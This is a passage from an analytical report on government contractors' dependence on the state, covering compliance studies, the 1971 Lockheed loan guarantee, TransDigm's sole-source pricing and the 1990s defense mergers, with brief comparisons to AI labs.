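Leonard notes that studies of the late 1960s and early 1970s found affirmative action among contractors generally ineffective in white-collar and skilled jobs. Using data on nearly 10,000 establishments, Leonard found that in the late 1970s it generally raised minority employment, in skilled white-collar jobs as well as unskilled ones. Better data may explain part of the difference, but enforcement probably mattered too, since even a contractor that has depended on the government for years may ignore a demand that nobody checks. Kalev and Dobbin, in *Enforcement of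 Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (2006), compared lawsuits with compliance reviews, in which officials inspect an employer's practices. The reviews seemed better able to produce lasting change, but how well they worked depended on the regulatory climate of the time.

### Taxes and bargaining power

Taxes are a harder test than letters because paying more tax costs a company money. *The Effect of Political Sensitivity and Bargaining Power on Taxes* (Mills, Nutter and Schwab, 2013) measures a federal contractor's political sensitivity by combining how visible its contracts make it with how much it relies on them. Politically sensitive contractors paid more federal tax, other things equal, but the increase was smaller for those with more bargaining power.

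Emerson's rule implies the same thing, because it covers dependence in both directions. Two contractors might each get 30 percent of their revenue from the government, one by selling office furniture and the other by making the only engine that fits a class of naval ship. Both would suffer badly if they lost the business, but the government could replace the furniture maker within weeks. The furniture maker therefore has more reason to avoid a public quarrel over a tax shelter. Anyone who looked only at the share of revenue from government would expect the two companies to behave alike.

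Contractors may pay the extra tax because the tax authorities examine them more closely, rather than as a favor to an important customer. Gillette, Polk and Stinson tested this in *Targets of Convenience?*, using up to 3,612 yearly observations of federal contractors, starting in 2013. Tax examinations are mostly confidential, so they used two indirect signs of scrutiny: how much a company discussed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in its annual report, and how the uncertain tax benefits it settled with the authorities compared with those that lapsed without an examination. Scrutiny was greater for companies with the largest contracts and for those that earned a larger share of their revenue from contracts.

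Gillette and colleagues suggest that an understaffed agency may prefer to target companies that are easy to find and unlikely to fight back. If so, contractors pay more tax partly because the state collects it, and their dependence on the state as a customer only makes them more convenient targets. For regulators other than the IRS, the associations mostly ran in a different direction, so government agencies do not seem to act together in putting pressure on contractors.

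One agency's contracts can still affect how another agency treats a company. In *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*, Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026) studied Pentagon contractors and the federal agency that inspects workplaces for safety. Contractors with fixed-price contracts received less oversight from that agency, and those with cost-plus contracts received more. The researchers suggest that a fixed budget and thorough vetting before the award make inspectors less worried about opportunism.

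### Financial reports and wages

Government purchasing can also change a company in ways the government did not ask for. Before awarding a contract, American officials check whether the company's finances and accounting system are adequate, and under a cost-plus contract they also audit its costs in detail. Samuels (2018), in *Government procurement and changes in firm transparency*, a draft of an article later published in the *Accounting Review*, argues that this scrutiny improves a company's internal records, which lets its managers tell investors more.

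Samuels matched federal contracts from 2000 to 2016 to listed American companies and found 3,108 with at least one contract. The table compares companies that had no contracts with those in the top tenth by contract value relative to sales, after adjusting for size, profitability and other differences.

| Measure | Average for all companies | Companies with the largest contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a forecast during the year | 47 percent | About 11 percent more likely |
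| Forecasts per year | 4.8 | 2 more |
| Kinds of figure forecast | About 1 | 0.4 more |
| Days from year-end to earnings announcement | 51 | 2.5 fewer |
| Trading days when the share price did not move | About 10 | Nearly 1 fewer |

Samuels uses the last measure because an unchanged price usually means little trading, which can be a sign of poor public information. The differences are modest, except in the number of forecasts.

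Wages are closer to Salancik's subject, since the government wants its contractors to pay workers properly whatever the contractors produce. In *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance*, Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz examined wage theft, which includes unpaid overtime and pay below the legal minimum. Their sample was 346 listed companies from 2001 to early 2020, all of which the Labor Department had investigated at least once.

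In the raw figures, companies with more government business had more violations. Larger companies had more of both, which probably explains much of this. Once Chircop and colleagues controlled for size, industry, state and other factors, the relation reversed. They sorted companies into fifths by contracts as a share of sales, and each step up was associated with a drop of about 8 percent in their measure of violations and about 5 percent in their measure of penalties. The negative relation held under several other statistical models and when they controlled for lobbying. But because it appears only after controls are added, the finding depends heavily on whether they chose the right ones.

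In both studies, the effect was stronger where officials had more reason to look closely. Chircop and colleagues found a larger reduction in wage theft under cost-plus contracts and at companies with weak internal controls. Samuels found that larger contracts improved reporting more when the company had to submit cost data, follow special accounting standards or make a product with no commercial market. So inspection may explain more of the improvement than fear of losing a customer does. Since commercial products are not subject to most of these inspections, an ordinary contract would probably change a lab's conduct less than these results suggest.

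### Do compliant firms win the contracts?

Suppose 50 of 100 companies obey wage laws. Officials prefer law-abiding suppliers, so they give contracts to 40 of the companies that obey and 10 of those that do not. Now 80 percent of contractors obey the law, compared with 20 percent of the other companies, although no company has changed its behavior. A researcher who saw the companies only after the contracts were awarded could easily conclude that the contracts caused the difference.

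Officials choose contractors partly on their past conduct. Federal purchasing rules require a contractor to have a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. Chircop and colleagues cite a 2018 article by Caroline Flammer, who found that companies with better records of social responsibility won more federal contracts. They also cite evidence that the government cuts its contracts with a company by around 15 percent after a fraud investigation, even when the case ends in a settlement. *Valuing Ideological Customer Capital*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that officials may also consider a company's ideology, even in open competitions.

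Political connections could produce the same pattern. *Does a company's political power affect its success in obtaining federal contracts?*, a press summary of a study in *Contemporary Economic Policy*, covers large and midsize American companies from 1999 to 2019. Companies with more political power won more and larger contracts, on better terms, and ties to local politicians helped more than ties to national ones. A well-connected company might therefore win contracts and also adopt policies that please its political friends, without either causing the other.

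Selection could also explain Salancik's correlation, but this is less likely because the Pentagon is unlikely to have chosen contractors by how they answered letters from job seekers. A more plausible alternative is that companies dependent on government work had larger personnel departments, which were used to federal paperwork and routinely answered such letters properly.

Following companies through their first contract is one way to separate the two explanations. Samuels paired each new contractor, which had gone at least two years without government business, with a similar company that had no contracts. Over the four years before and after the first award, the new contractors began issuing more forecasts, of more kinds, and their shares traded more actively. They did not become more likely to issue any forecasts at all. They also announced earnings faster than similar companies in their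 industry, but this result disappeared when Samuels compared each company only with its own past.

Chircop and colleagues compared first-time contractors with established ones over 24 quarters. Violations fell more among first-time contractors. Penalties also fell more in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Because these comparisons look at the same company before and after an award, they rule out the explanation that contractors were always more honest. The company could still have changed for another reason at about the same time. For example, a new chief executive might clean up the payroll and start bidding for government work in the same year. Samuels also acknowledges that a contract is good news, which managers like to share with investors whether or not anyone is auditing them.

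Studying a rule change among existing contractors avoids this problem, because they already had the government as a customer and winning its business could not explain a change. In 1970, Congress set up a board to write uniform cost accounting standards for defense contractors, over the industry's objections. Samuels compared 72 of the 100 largest military contractors with 2,832 other companies in the same industries from 1966 to 1974. After the law, the contractors had about five fewer days a year without a share price movement, relative to the other companies. The published article also reports greater improvement among companies subject to the board.

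Some of the improvement came before the law, perhaps because Congress had begun holding hearings on contractors' profits in the late 1960s. Samuels compared the gap between the two groups in each year with the gap in 1969. The gap was wider before 1969, stayed about the same from 1970 to 1972 and narrowed further only in 1973.

This evidence is also hard to apply to AI labs because the tests that deal best with selection compare companies with and without a contract, or before and after a rule, not companies that get 5 percent of their sales from the government with those that get 50 percent. The 1970 law, for example, applied to national defense contracts above $100,000, regardless of how much else the company sold. The studies that do use the share of sales mostly compare different companies, so selection may explain their results. A better test would use something like a defense budget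 cut that took away much of some contractors' government business and little of others'. If dependence causes compliance, the contractors that lost more should become less compliant, because their remaining government business matters less to them.

The largest synthesis of research on the theory, Drees and Heugens's *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (2013), does not fill this gap. This meta-analysis combines the statistical results of 157 tests and supports the theory's main predictions that dependent organizations form alliances, share directors, merge and bring production in-house, and that these arrangements leave them more autonomous and more legitimate in the eyes of others. Greater autonomy went with better performance, but greater legitimacy did not. After American authorities tightened their merger guidelines, companies turned from mergers to alliances and joint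 ventures, which fits the idea that organizations use whatever means are available to escape dependence. But these tests, like most tests of the theory, examine how organizations manage dependence, so even very strong results would not show that dependent suppliers comply.

### How much these companies had at stake

Most contractors depend on the government very little. In Samuels's sample, federal contracts averaged about 5 percent of a contractor's annual sales, but a few very dependent companies pulled the average up. For the median contractor, the share was 0.1 percent, and the contracts were worth about $628,000 a year. A share of 5 percent put a contractor in the top 10 percent, and only the top 1 percent got 77 percent or more of their sales from the government.

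A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, including $200 million from its government, would get 1 percent of its revenue from that government. That is above the median contractor's 0.1 percent but below the 5 percent needed to reach the top tenth, where Samuels measured the differences in the table.

Dependence may have other effects when government accounts for a larger share of sales. Samuels cites work by Cohen and Malloy, which found that companies with more than 10 percent of their sales from the government invested less in physical and intellectual capital than others in their industry, and that their sales grew more slowly. Cohen and Malloy concluded that relying on the government may weaken a company's incentive to compete and innovate. A lab that gets 1 percent of its sales from government would be far below that threshold.

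The share of sales also measures only the magnitude of an exchange, and none of these studies measures its criticality. If a lab gave in easily when only 1 percent of its revenue was at stake, it most likely feared losing something else the government controlled.

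## Lockheed in 1971: a contractor the state would not let fail

Mutual dependence should give a government a reason to keep a supplier in business. The best-known American example is the Lockheed Aircraft Corporation, which nearly ran out of money in the summer of 1971 and survived because Congress agreed to guarantee its bank loans.

Lockheed was the country's largest defense contractor. It made transport planes, submarine-hunting aircraft and the missiles for the Navy's submarines. The armed services had awarded Lockheed more than $1.5 billion in contracts in each of the previous three fiscal years, according to *Implementation Of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act*, a 1972 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

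A 1974 GAO report put the government's share of Lockheed's 1972 sales at 74 percent. The share was probably higher in 1971, because Lockheed didn't deliver its first new airliners until April 1972, and they brought in 12 percent of that year's sales. Without them, the government's share of 1972 sales would have been about 84 percent, which would have put Lockheed in the top 1 percent of Samuels's much later sample of contractors.

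### Two aircraft in trouble

Lockheed's military trouble came mainly from the C-5A, a giant transport plane it began developing for the Air Force in 1965. Lockheed had apparently bid too low, and the contract did little to discourage overruns. According to an EBSCO reference article, the ceiling price for the first batch was 30 percent above the target. If costs went over the ceiling, a formula multiplied the percentage overrun by 1.5 and raised the price of the second batch by the result. The multiplier rose to 2 once costs passed 140 percent of the target. Costs 6 percent over the ceiling would therefore have raised the second batch's price by about 9 percent. Lockheed could have recovered some of its losses this way if the Air Force bought enough of those planes.

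The price of the C-5A program rose from $3.4 billion to $4.5 billion, and the cost of each plane nearly doubled as the Air Force cut its order. In January 1971, Aviation Week reported that Lockheed had rejected a fixed loss on the C-5A and planned to keep litigating. Lockheed later settled for a loss of $200 million, according to Time's *Star-Crossed Lockheed*. GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984) put the cost of settling all of Lockheed's disputes with the Pentagon at $484 million over several years.

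Lockheed had meanwhile returned to the airliner business with the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied jet, and had underestimated the cost. By August 1971 it had $652 million invested in the plane, almost 70 percent of its current assets (those it expected to turn into cash or use up within about a year). Its other current assets fell $38.5 million short of its short-term debts. GAO thought Lockheed could probably have managed without help if Rolls-Royce, the British company that made the TriStar's engines, had not gone into receivership in February 1971.

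Lockheed could not afford to start over with another engine, according to Aviation Week's *Nearly 50 Years Apart, Lockheed Bailout Resonates During Boeing Crisis*. The British government would not support production of the engines unless Washington guaranteed aid to Lockheed. A group of 24 banks had already lent the company $400 million and would not lend more unless Washington guaranteed repayment.

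Finding other customers is a standard remedy for dependence on one, but it nearly destroyed Lockheed. In testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), the political scientist James Kurth described how General Dynamics, another large contractor, lost so much on an airliner in the early 1960s that it needed a military contract to avoid bankruptcy. Both cases fit the prediction that specialized suppliers find it costly to leave their main customer.

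### A majority of one

Nixon (1971) said in *Statement About Legislation To Provide Emergency Loan Guarantees for Major Business Enterprises* that the administration had first sought help for Lockheed alone but now accepted a broader bill, open to any major company with temporary financial problems. Lockheed was the only company that applied.

Supporters argued that a bankruptcy could cost 60,000 jobs just as the country was recovering from a recession. They also worried about who would meet the military's needs, and about leaving Boeing and McDonnell Douglas as the only American makers of large airliners. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin led the opposition. Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle* describes a campaign against him of letters, speeches to parent-teacher associations and a boycott of Wisconsin cheese and beer.

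The Pentagon was less enthusiastic. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard endorsed the guarantee before a Senate committee but warned against setting a precedent of helping any company that got into trouble. According to Time, he argued that Lockheed might be a special case because of the jobs at stake.

The House approved the guarantee by 192 votes to 189. The Senate followed on August 2, by 49 votes to 48, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 164*.

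The U.S. *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* let a board guarantee up to $250 million in loans. Its members were the treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Before guaranteeing a loan, they had to find that the borrower's failure would seriously harm the economy or employment in the country or a region, that it could not get credit on reasonable terms, and that it was likely to repay. The Pentagon had no seat on the board, and the act did not require a finding that the armed forces needed the company.

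### What Lockheed gave up

In return, Lockheed lost much of its financial freedom. While it owed money on the guaranteed loans, it needed a waiver to pay dividends on its common stock. The board could inspect its books and block asset sales that might affect repayment. If the board blamed bad management for the company's inability to borrow, it had to require management changes before guaranteeing any loan. Lockheed also had to submit a spending plan for each advance and open its accounts to GAO's auditors.

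Lockheed paid a 2.3 percent fee on its guaranteed borrowing and pledged assets with a book value of $250.5 million, including the shares of Lockheed Missiles and Space, the subsidiary that made submarine missiles.

Lockheed also needed written consent from the board and the banks to merge, change the nature of its business or enter another major venture outside government work. GAO noted that even a longer-range version of the TriStar required approval. The restriction protected the lenders and the Treasury but made it harder for Lockheed to reduce its dependence on military orders. An AI lab that accepted federal backing for its data-center debts on similar terms would have the same problem.

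Most of these controls concerned repayment, and none let officials tell Lockheed what weapons to build or whom to sell to. But oversight spread beyond the loans in 1975, when the Senate Banking Committee asked GAO to look into Lockheed's payments to foreign officials and political organizations to promote its business abroad. *GAO Report on Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (Staats, 1976) covers both that request and the loans.

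In 1971 Lockheed forecast that it would borrow $150 million under the guarantee, but by February 1974 it had borrowed $220 million. It then expected to use the full $250 million and wanted to delay final repayment from 1975 to 1977. In October 1977 it replaced the guarantee with an ordinary line of credit from its banks. By then the government had collected $26.5 million in fees and $4.9 million in interest, and had spent $0.9 million on administration, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1978). The Treasury came out about $30.5 million ahead, after risking up to $250 million.

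### Contracts for idle production lines

Congress seldom votes to rescue a company. Kurth argued before the Joint Committee on Defense Production that the Pentagon often protected contractors less visibly, by giving them new work. When a major aerospace production line was about to fall idle, it would receive a new contract, usually for a technically better version of what it already made. Kurth called this pattern the follow-on imperative.

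Military officers tended to see a large production line as a national resource and thought it reckless to let one wither. The company's managers, bankers and workers naturally agreed. Only a few lines could make each kind of aircraft, and several were in states with many electoral votes. Kurth listed nine major lines and found that the follow-on imperative could explain 15 of 17 major contracts between 1960 and 1977. These are some of the clearest examples:

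| Production line | Production ending | Production starting |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Missiles and Space | Polaris missile, 1968 | Poseidon missile, 1968 |
| Lockheed-Georgia | C-141 transport, 1968 | C-5A transport, 1968 |
| Boeing | Minuteman missile, 1968 | Minuteman III missile, 1968 |
| Vought | F-8 fighter, 1966 | A-7 attack aircraft, 1966 |
| McDonnell | F-4 fighter, 1972 | F-15 fighter, 1973 |

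Kurth said that in at least three cases the officials who evaluated the bids had preferred another company and their superiors had overruled them. This was his reply to the objection that a company that has just built one missile is probably the best choice to build the next. In one of these cases, the C-5A, the evaluators chose Boeing, but Lockheed got the contract because, Kurth said, it needed the work. If he is right, the government had already protected Lockheed in 1965, with a contract that later helped bring the company close to bankruptcy.

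Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official who testified at the same hearing, accepted that idle companies tended to win but doubted that officials were taking pity on them. He argued that a company short of work puts its best people on the next proposal and offers a very low price, while one that has just won a large contract has less reason to do so and its best people are busy. He also cited a recent helicopter competition in which Vertol badly needed the order, but the Pentagon gave it to a company that already had more than 1,000 similar helicopters to build. Kurth conceded that harder bidding by idle companies could explain some awards, and did not claim that the follow-on imperative explained all of them.

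The count of 15 is also rather generous. Kurth included the B-1 bomber as a delayed follow-on to the B-70, although work on the B-1 began six years after the B-70 ended. He also counted modifications to existing transports and the MX missile, which Boeing had not yet won the right to produce. With only nine lines, each handling one large project after another, some new contracts would have started near the end of old ones by chance, and Kurth did not estimate how many.

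The three cases in which senior officials overruled the evaluators are better evidence, because neither a company's experience nor an attractive bid from a company that needed work explains the officials' decisions. But the government kept other evaluations secret, so outsiders could not tell how often officials had overruled the evaluators in favor of a company that did not need the work.

Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, tested the idea and a related "bail-out" imperative against major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. The idea helped to explain many of them, but not the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, which strategy and bureaucratic interests seemed to explain better. Kurth concluded that no single theory was enough.

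An earlier case also shows that a troubled contractor could not count on help. In 1951 the aircraft maker Martin asked for a government loan, and Stuart Symington, who headed the federal lending agency, refused. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, suggests that ill feeling may have played a part. During World War II, Glenn Martin had told a hearing that the company would not modify a bomber with a high accident rate. The hearing's chairman was Harry Truman, who was president by 1951.

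### The A-12 and the P-7A

By 1990, many contractors were losing money on fixed-price contracts to develop new weapons. One was Lockheed, which had agreed in January 1989 to develop the P-7A, a patrol plane for the Navy, for $600 million. Lockheed had expected the P-7A to resemble an older plane, but the Navy's requirements called for an almost entirely new one. The projected overrun was as much as $1 billion. The contract also gave the Navy options to buy finished planes for about $40 million each, some $7 million less than Lockheed expected them to cost.

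Lockheed asked for better terms. The Navy refused and in July 1990 terminated the contract for default, holding Lockheed at fault. It could then demand its money back, or hire another manufacturer and sue Lockheed for the extra cost. People in the industry told the Los Angeles Times, in *No Bailout Is Foreseen on Defense Pacts*, that the Navy would rather give up one airplane than set a precedent. Contractors' past and expected losses on such contracts may have approached $6 billion.

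The A-12 was a much larger loss. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had a $4.8 billion contract to develop this carrier-based stealth attack plane, and the Navy and Marines had planned to buy 858. The program fell behind schedule and went over budget. FAS's *A-12 Avenger II* cites one estimate that the plane would have taken up 70 percent of the Navy's aircraft budget within three years.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney declined to recommend extraordinary relief for the two companies and canceled the program on January 7, 1991. The Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded the return of $1.33 billion it had already paid. The companies sued to keep that money and claimed well over $1 billion more for costs they said the government owed them. The litigation lasted 23 years, with five trials and three appeals, one of which reached the Supreme Court. According to Air & Space Forces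 Magazine's *The A-12, Settled At Last* (2014), each side was ahead by more than a billion dollars at different points.

Under the 2014 settlement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*, the government paid nothing and the companies provided goods and services worth $400 million, half from each. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, supplied three electronic warfare jets and a credit on an existing contract. General Dynamics gave a credit toward a destroyer it was building. The Navy had thus kept buying major weapons from both companies while it fought them in court.

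### Why Lockheed got help in 1971

The most important difference is that in 1971 the government stood to lose Lockheed itself, which was close to bankruptcy. By 1990 Lockheed had already set aside $300 million for losses on the P-7A, and its chairman, Daniel Tellep, thought the company might be better off without the contract. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics also survived the loss of the A-12. The Navy could therefore refuse to rescue these programs without losing the companies that ran them.

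The Pentagon had also been fairly hard on Lockheed in 1971, making it take a $200 million loss on the C-5A. Congress provided the guarantee, which supported an airliner that Lockheed built in a mainly commercial division. Members of Congress were concerned about jobs in their districts, while Packard and, two decades later, the Navy had to consider that other contractors might ask for the same favor. The fear of setting a precedent was probably stronger in 1990 because so many companies were losing money at once.

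It is much less clear that Lockheed was irreplaceable. No other company was an obvious source for its submarine missiles, but Kurth thought in 1977 that the country could let Lockheed-Georgia, which had built the C-5A, shrink gradually. Bankruptcy might not have stopped production either. In June 1970 the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt after opponents blocked a federal loan guarantee. Its trains kept running because the law did not allow a bankrupt railroad to simply shut down, and Congress later spent billions of dollars on a successor. No such law protected Lockheed, but a court could still have reorganized it, and the government would have had good reason to keep ordering missiles.

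These cases therefore give only weak support to the prediction that the state protects suppliers it cannot replace. The Senate approved Lockheed's rescue by one vote, under a law that made the effect on jobs and the economy the test for aid. A large employer whose products the Pentagon could easily have bought elsewhere might have won the same vote.

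## TransDigm and the defense mergers: suppliers the buyer cannot replace

Lockheed depended on the government for most of its sales. Some smaller suppliers depend on the government much less, yet make parts that the armed forces cannot get from anyone else. These suppliers are a hard test of the prediction that a dominant buyer holds prices down.

TransDigm, founded in Cleveland in 1993, makes specialized aircraft parts such as valves, batteries, latches and seat belts. It has grown largely by buying other manufacturers, 60 of them by 2017. Its officials told government auditors that they consider up to 400 companies a year, reject most because their products are not specialized enough, and usually buy two or three. TransDigm estimated in 2017 that 80 percent of its revenue came from products for which it was the only source.

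While engineers are designing an aircraft, several companies could usually make a given part, and competition keeps their profits low. The winner often becomes the only supplier and may sell the part for 45 to 60 years, first for new aircraft and later as a replacement. Because the government has already paid for the aircraft, it is vulnerable to the hold-up problem.

TransDigm sets prices by what customers will pay rather than by what a part costs to make. Auditors found 46 parts that the government had bought both before and after TransDigm acquired the maker, and 44 of them cost more at the first purchase after the acquisition. The price of a battery charger, for example, had been rising by 2.3 percent a year and then rose by 60 percent in one year. The auditors did not adjust for other possible causes, such as more expensive materials, but to explain the pattern, these would have had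 to coincide with many separate acquisitions.

### Two audits and two requests for a refund

After members of Congress complained about these prices, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined them in *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) and *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021). Both reports treated a profit of up to 15 percent of cost as reasonable and called anything above that excess profit.

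| | 2019 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of purchases | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
| Sample | 47 parts, 113 contracts | 107 parts, 153 contracts |
| Value of contracts | $29.7 million | $38.3 million |
| Parts with excess profit | 46 | 105 |
| Excess profit | $16.1 million | $20.8 million |
| Contracts for which officials asked for cost data | 16 | 27 |
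| Contracts for which TransDigm refused | 15 | 25 |

The 2019 audit found excess profit on 46 parts, for which the government paid $26.2 million. Without the excess it would have paid $10.1 million, which is cost plus 15 percent, so the parts must have cost TransDigm about $8.8 million, or about a third of what the government paid. The only part with a reasonable profit, 11 percent, was also the only one for which an official had used the company's cost data to judge the price.

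The samples were not random, so the totals don't show how much TransDigm overcharged on all its contracts. But the problem is not limited to TransDigm. At least nine DoD OIG reports since 1998 had described contractors that refused to share cost data, including Bell Helicopter and the brake maker Meggitt.

In January 2019, the Pentagon asked TransDigm to refund the first $16.1 million. The company agreed in May, a week after its executives appeared before a House committee. Inside Defense quoted the committee's chairman, Elijah Cummings, as saying the refund would not have happened without the hearing.

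In January 2022, the Pentagon sent TransDigm and its subsidiaries 31 letters asking for another $20.8 million in refunds. At a House hearing that month, Carolyn Maloney, who now chaired the committee, complained that the company had paid the first refund without changing its behavior. By March 17 the company had repaid none of the $20.8 million, according to a letter sent to it by Maloney and Republican Senator Grassley (2022). A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not compel a voluntary refund, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon contractor accused of overcharges is pursued by lawmakers*.

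The second request was for about 3 percent of TransDigm's 2021 net income, so the company could easily have paid it. But paying again might have invited a third request, since Maloney and Grassley had already noted that the auditors had looked at only 3 percent of the company's contracts.

### Why officials did not know the costs

The law that makes contractors certify their costs applied only to contracts above $750,000, and from July 2018 only to those above $2 million. If an official needed a dozen valves to get a helicopter flying again and TransDigm offered them for $40,000, the law would not have required the company to certify its costs. The armed forces tend to buy spare parts in small quantities, so few orders are large enough for the law to apply. Of the 5,113 contracts the Pentagon gave TransDigm between January 2017 and June 2019, 98 percent were below $750,000 and 72 percent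 were below $50,000.

The official can still ask for uncertified cost data, which may be the same figures without the legal guarantee. But no rule requires the company to provide them before it gets the contract. TransDigm told officials that the figures were proprietary, that the order was too small to call for them, or that company policy forbade sharing them. Three officials told the auditors they had not asked because the company had refused before.

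Next, the official compares the offer with the price the government last paid. Purchasing rules put this method ahead of cost analysis, and officials relied on it for 104 of the 153 contracts in the 2021 audit. It works only if the last price was reasonable. In 2015 one official compared TransDigm's offer with a 2012 price of $4,135 per part, negotiated, and recorded a saving of $53,125, but TransDigm still made $141,749 in excess profit on that order. By 2017 the part cost $7,325, almost six times its 2007 price, although inflation over the decade was about 16 percent.

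Asking for competing bids may not help either. In one competition, four other companies bid against TransDigm, but all four planned to buy the part from TransDigm and resell it. This met the legal definition of competition, and TransDigm still made $102,460 in excess profit. In The Capitol Forum's *TransDigm*, an unnamed former employee described how a seller could refuse to give cost data and send the official to a distributor. The distributor would then show its own cost, which was only the price on TransDigm's invoice.

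The official can pay or leave the helicopter on the ground. Twelve officials in the 2021 audit said they had needed parts urgently and bought them at TransDigm's price.

Another manufacturer could make a part if the government owned the design. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most military spare parts, believed that TransDigm owned the rights to 31 of the 107 parts and not to 14 others. It did not know who owned the rights to the remaining 62. A 1984 purchasing guide contained a warning about depending on one contractor for spare parts, but Pentagon policy on owning designs changed several times afterward. From 2001 the Pentagon preferred to pay contractors to keep equipment working, and owning the designs seemed not to matter under that arrangement.

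TransDigm also said its subsidiaries did not keep costs for each part in a form that was easy to compile. Yet it gave the auditors cost data for 152 of the 153 contracts. The Pentagon proposed legislation to make companies provide uncertified data when officials need it, but Congress left the proposal out of the defense act for fiscal 2021.

### The company's defense

A price can be legal and still show that the buyer has little power. In its response to the second audit, TransDigm (2021) said the auditors had found no wrongdoing. *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019), an article by lawyers in Inside Government Contracts, noted that the first audit had confirmed that both the company and the officials followed the law on cost data.

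TransDigm also called the 15 percent benchmark arbitrary. The auditors took it from a limit on fees for research under cost-plus contracts. TransDigm's contracts had fixed prices, so it bore more risk and could reasonably expect a higher profit. Even with a benchmark of 30 percent, the excess profit in the 2019 audit would have been nearly $15 million instead of $16.1 million.

Another objection was that the auditors measured profit against cost, when businesses usually measure it against revenue. The most extreme price in the 2021 audit was equivalent to charging about $3,966 for a part that cost $100 to make. The same excess profit, about $3,851, is 3,851 percent of the cost but 97 percent of the price.

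TransDigm also said the auditors had left out real costs. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, replied in *Watchdog Report Makes Case for Pentagon Reforms* that purchasing rules exclude interest and taxes from this kind of analysis. TransDigm's interest costs are large because it borrows heavily to buy companies, often for far more than the recorded value of their assets. If it pays so much because it expects to raise their prices, counting the interest as a cost would justify the price increases with debt taken on in expectation of them.

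TransDigm's best argument was that the Pentagon paid less than commercial customers did for similar parts. The auditors did not make this comparison, and if TransDigm is right, the government may have received a discount for being a large customer. But when a part has only one maker, airlines can't buy it elsewhere either, so the price they pay is a poor guide to what the part would cost under competition.

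High profits on spare parts could also repay a company for designing them and selling the first ones cheaply, like the prize for innovation that Rogerson described. But this explains less of TransDigm's profits, because prices rose after it bought companies whose parts were already in use. The 2019 auditors could not link the increases to any improvement in performance. For these parts, at least, the government paid far more than the costs plus a reasonable reward for innovation, which is evidence against the prediction that it would hold prices down.

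### What happened when the large contractors merged

The largest contractors also became harder to replace in the 1990s. The Pentagon has said that its number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to 5, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Defense Acknowledges that Contractor Consolidation has Created a National Security Risk* (2022).

The usual account is that the Pentagon itself caused the defense industry to consolidate. At a 1993 dinner later known as the Last Supper, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry urged executives to merge their companies because budgets were falling. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) argues that this account gives too much weight to a few government decisions and too little to other trends.

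In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) examined how the mergers affected the government as a buyer. They used records of 4.3 million contract awards and changes from 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 markets such as guided missiles and medical services. They focused on four large mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defense business.

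Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would be misleading. A company with a much better product might win most of a market and also receive contracts without competition, though neither caused the other. Carril and Duggan therefore used only the part of the change in concentration that each merger would have produced automatically. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small sellers. When companies with shares a and b merge, the measure rises by

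(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

The same merger can therefore matter a lot in one market and hardly at all in another. Before their merger, Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent of the market for weapons such as guns and Lockheed had 0.02 percent, so the predicted increase in concentration was about 0.0001. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.62 percent and Martin Marietta 4.86 percent, for a predicted increase of 0.021. If mergers change how the government buys, the change should be larger in missiles than in guns.

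Carril and Duggan found that a merger between two companies that each held 10 percent of a market raised the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. It also raised the share spent through cost-plus contracts by about 5 points, from an average of 15 percent.

Companies might have merged because they already expected less competition. To check this, Carril and Duggan looked at the proposed merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the Justice Department blocked in 1998. The markets where the two companies overlapped did not show the same changes, so a plan to merge was probably not a sign of changes that were coming anyway.

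Carril and Duggan found no clear rise in weapons costs after the mergers, although less competition and more cost-plus contracts should have raised them. Compared with other markets, spending fell somewhat in the markets the mergers affected most, and officials changed or canceled contracts there less often. Carril and Duggan also followed 194 major weapons programs. After a contractor merged, the total cost of its programs rose only 1 or 2 percent compared with other programs, a difference that could easily be chance.

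The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise. For the major programs, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percent to a rise of about 13 percent. The contract records do not show how many units the government bought, so lower spending could mean smaller orders instead of lower prices. The records also do not show quality, and a contractor with fewer rivals could have skimped on testing. If the mergers raised prices throughout the industry, comparing merged companies with the others would miss the increase.

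Carril and Duggan's preferred explanation is that the government still had power as a buyer. It was the largest customer in many of these markets and sometimes the only one, and it would keep buying for decades. Lockheed Martin gets about 70 percent of its revenue from the American government, so overcharging on one aircraft could hurt its chances of winning the next. The mergers may also have saved money by removing duplicate factories and staff, offsetting higher profit margins. Carril and Duggan could not separate the two explanations.

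The shift to cost-plus contracts suggests that suppliers did gain some bargaining power, even if prices had not yet risen, because these contracts move the risk of cost overruns to the government.

### Switching, time and knowledge of costs

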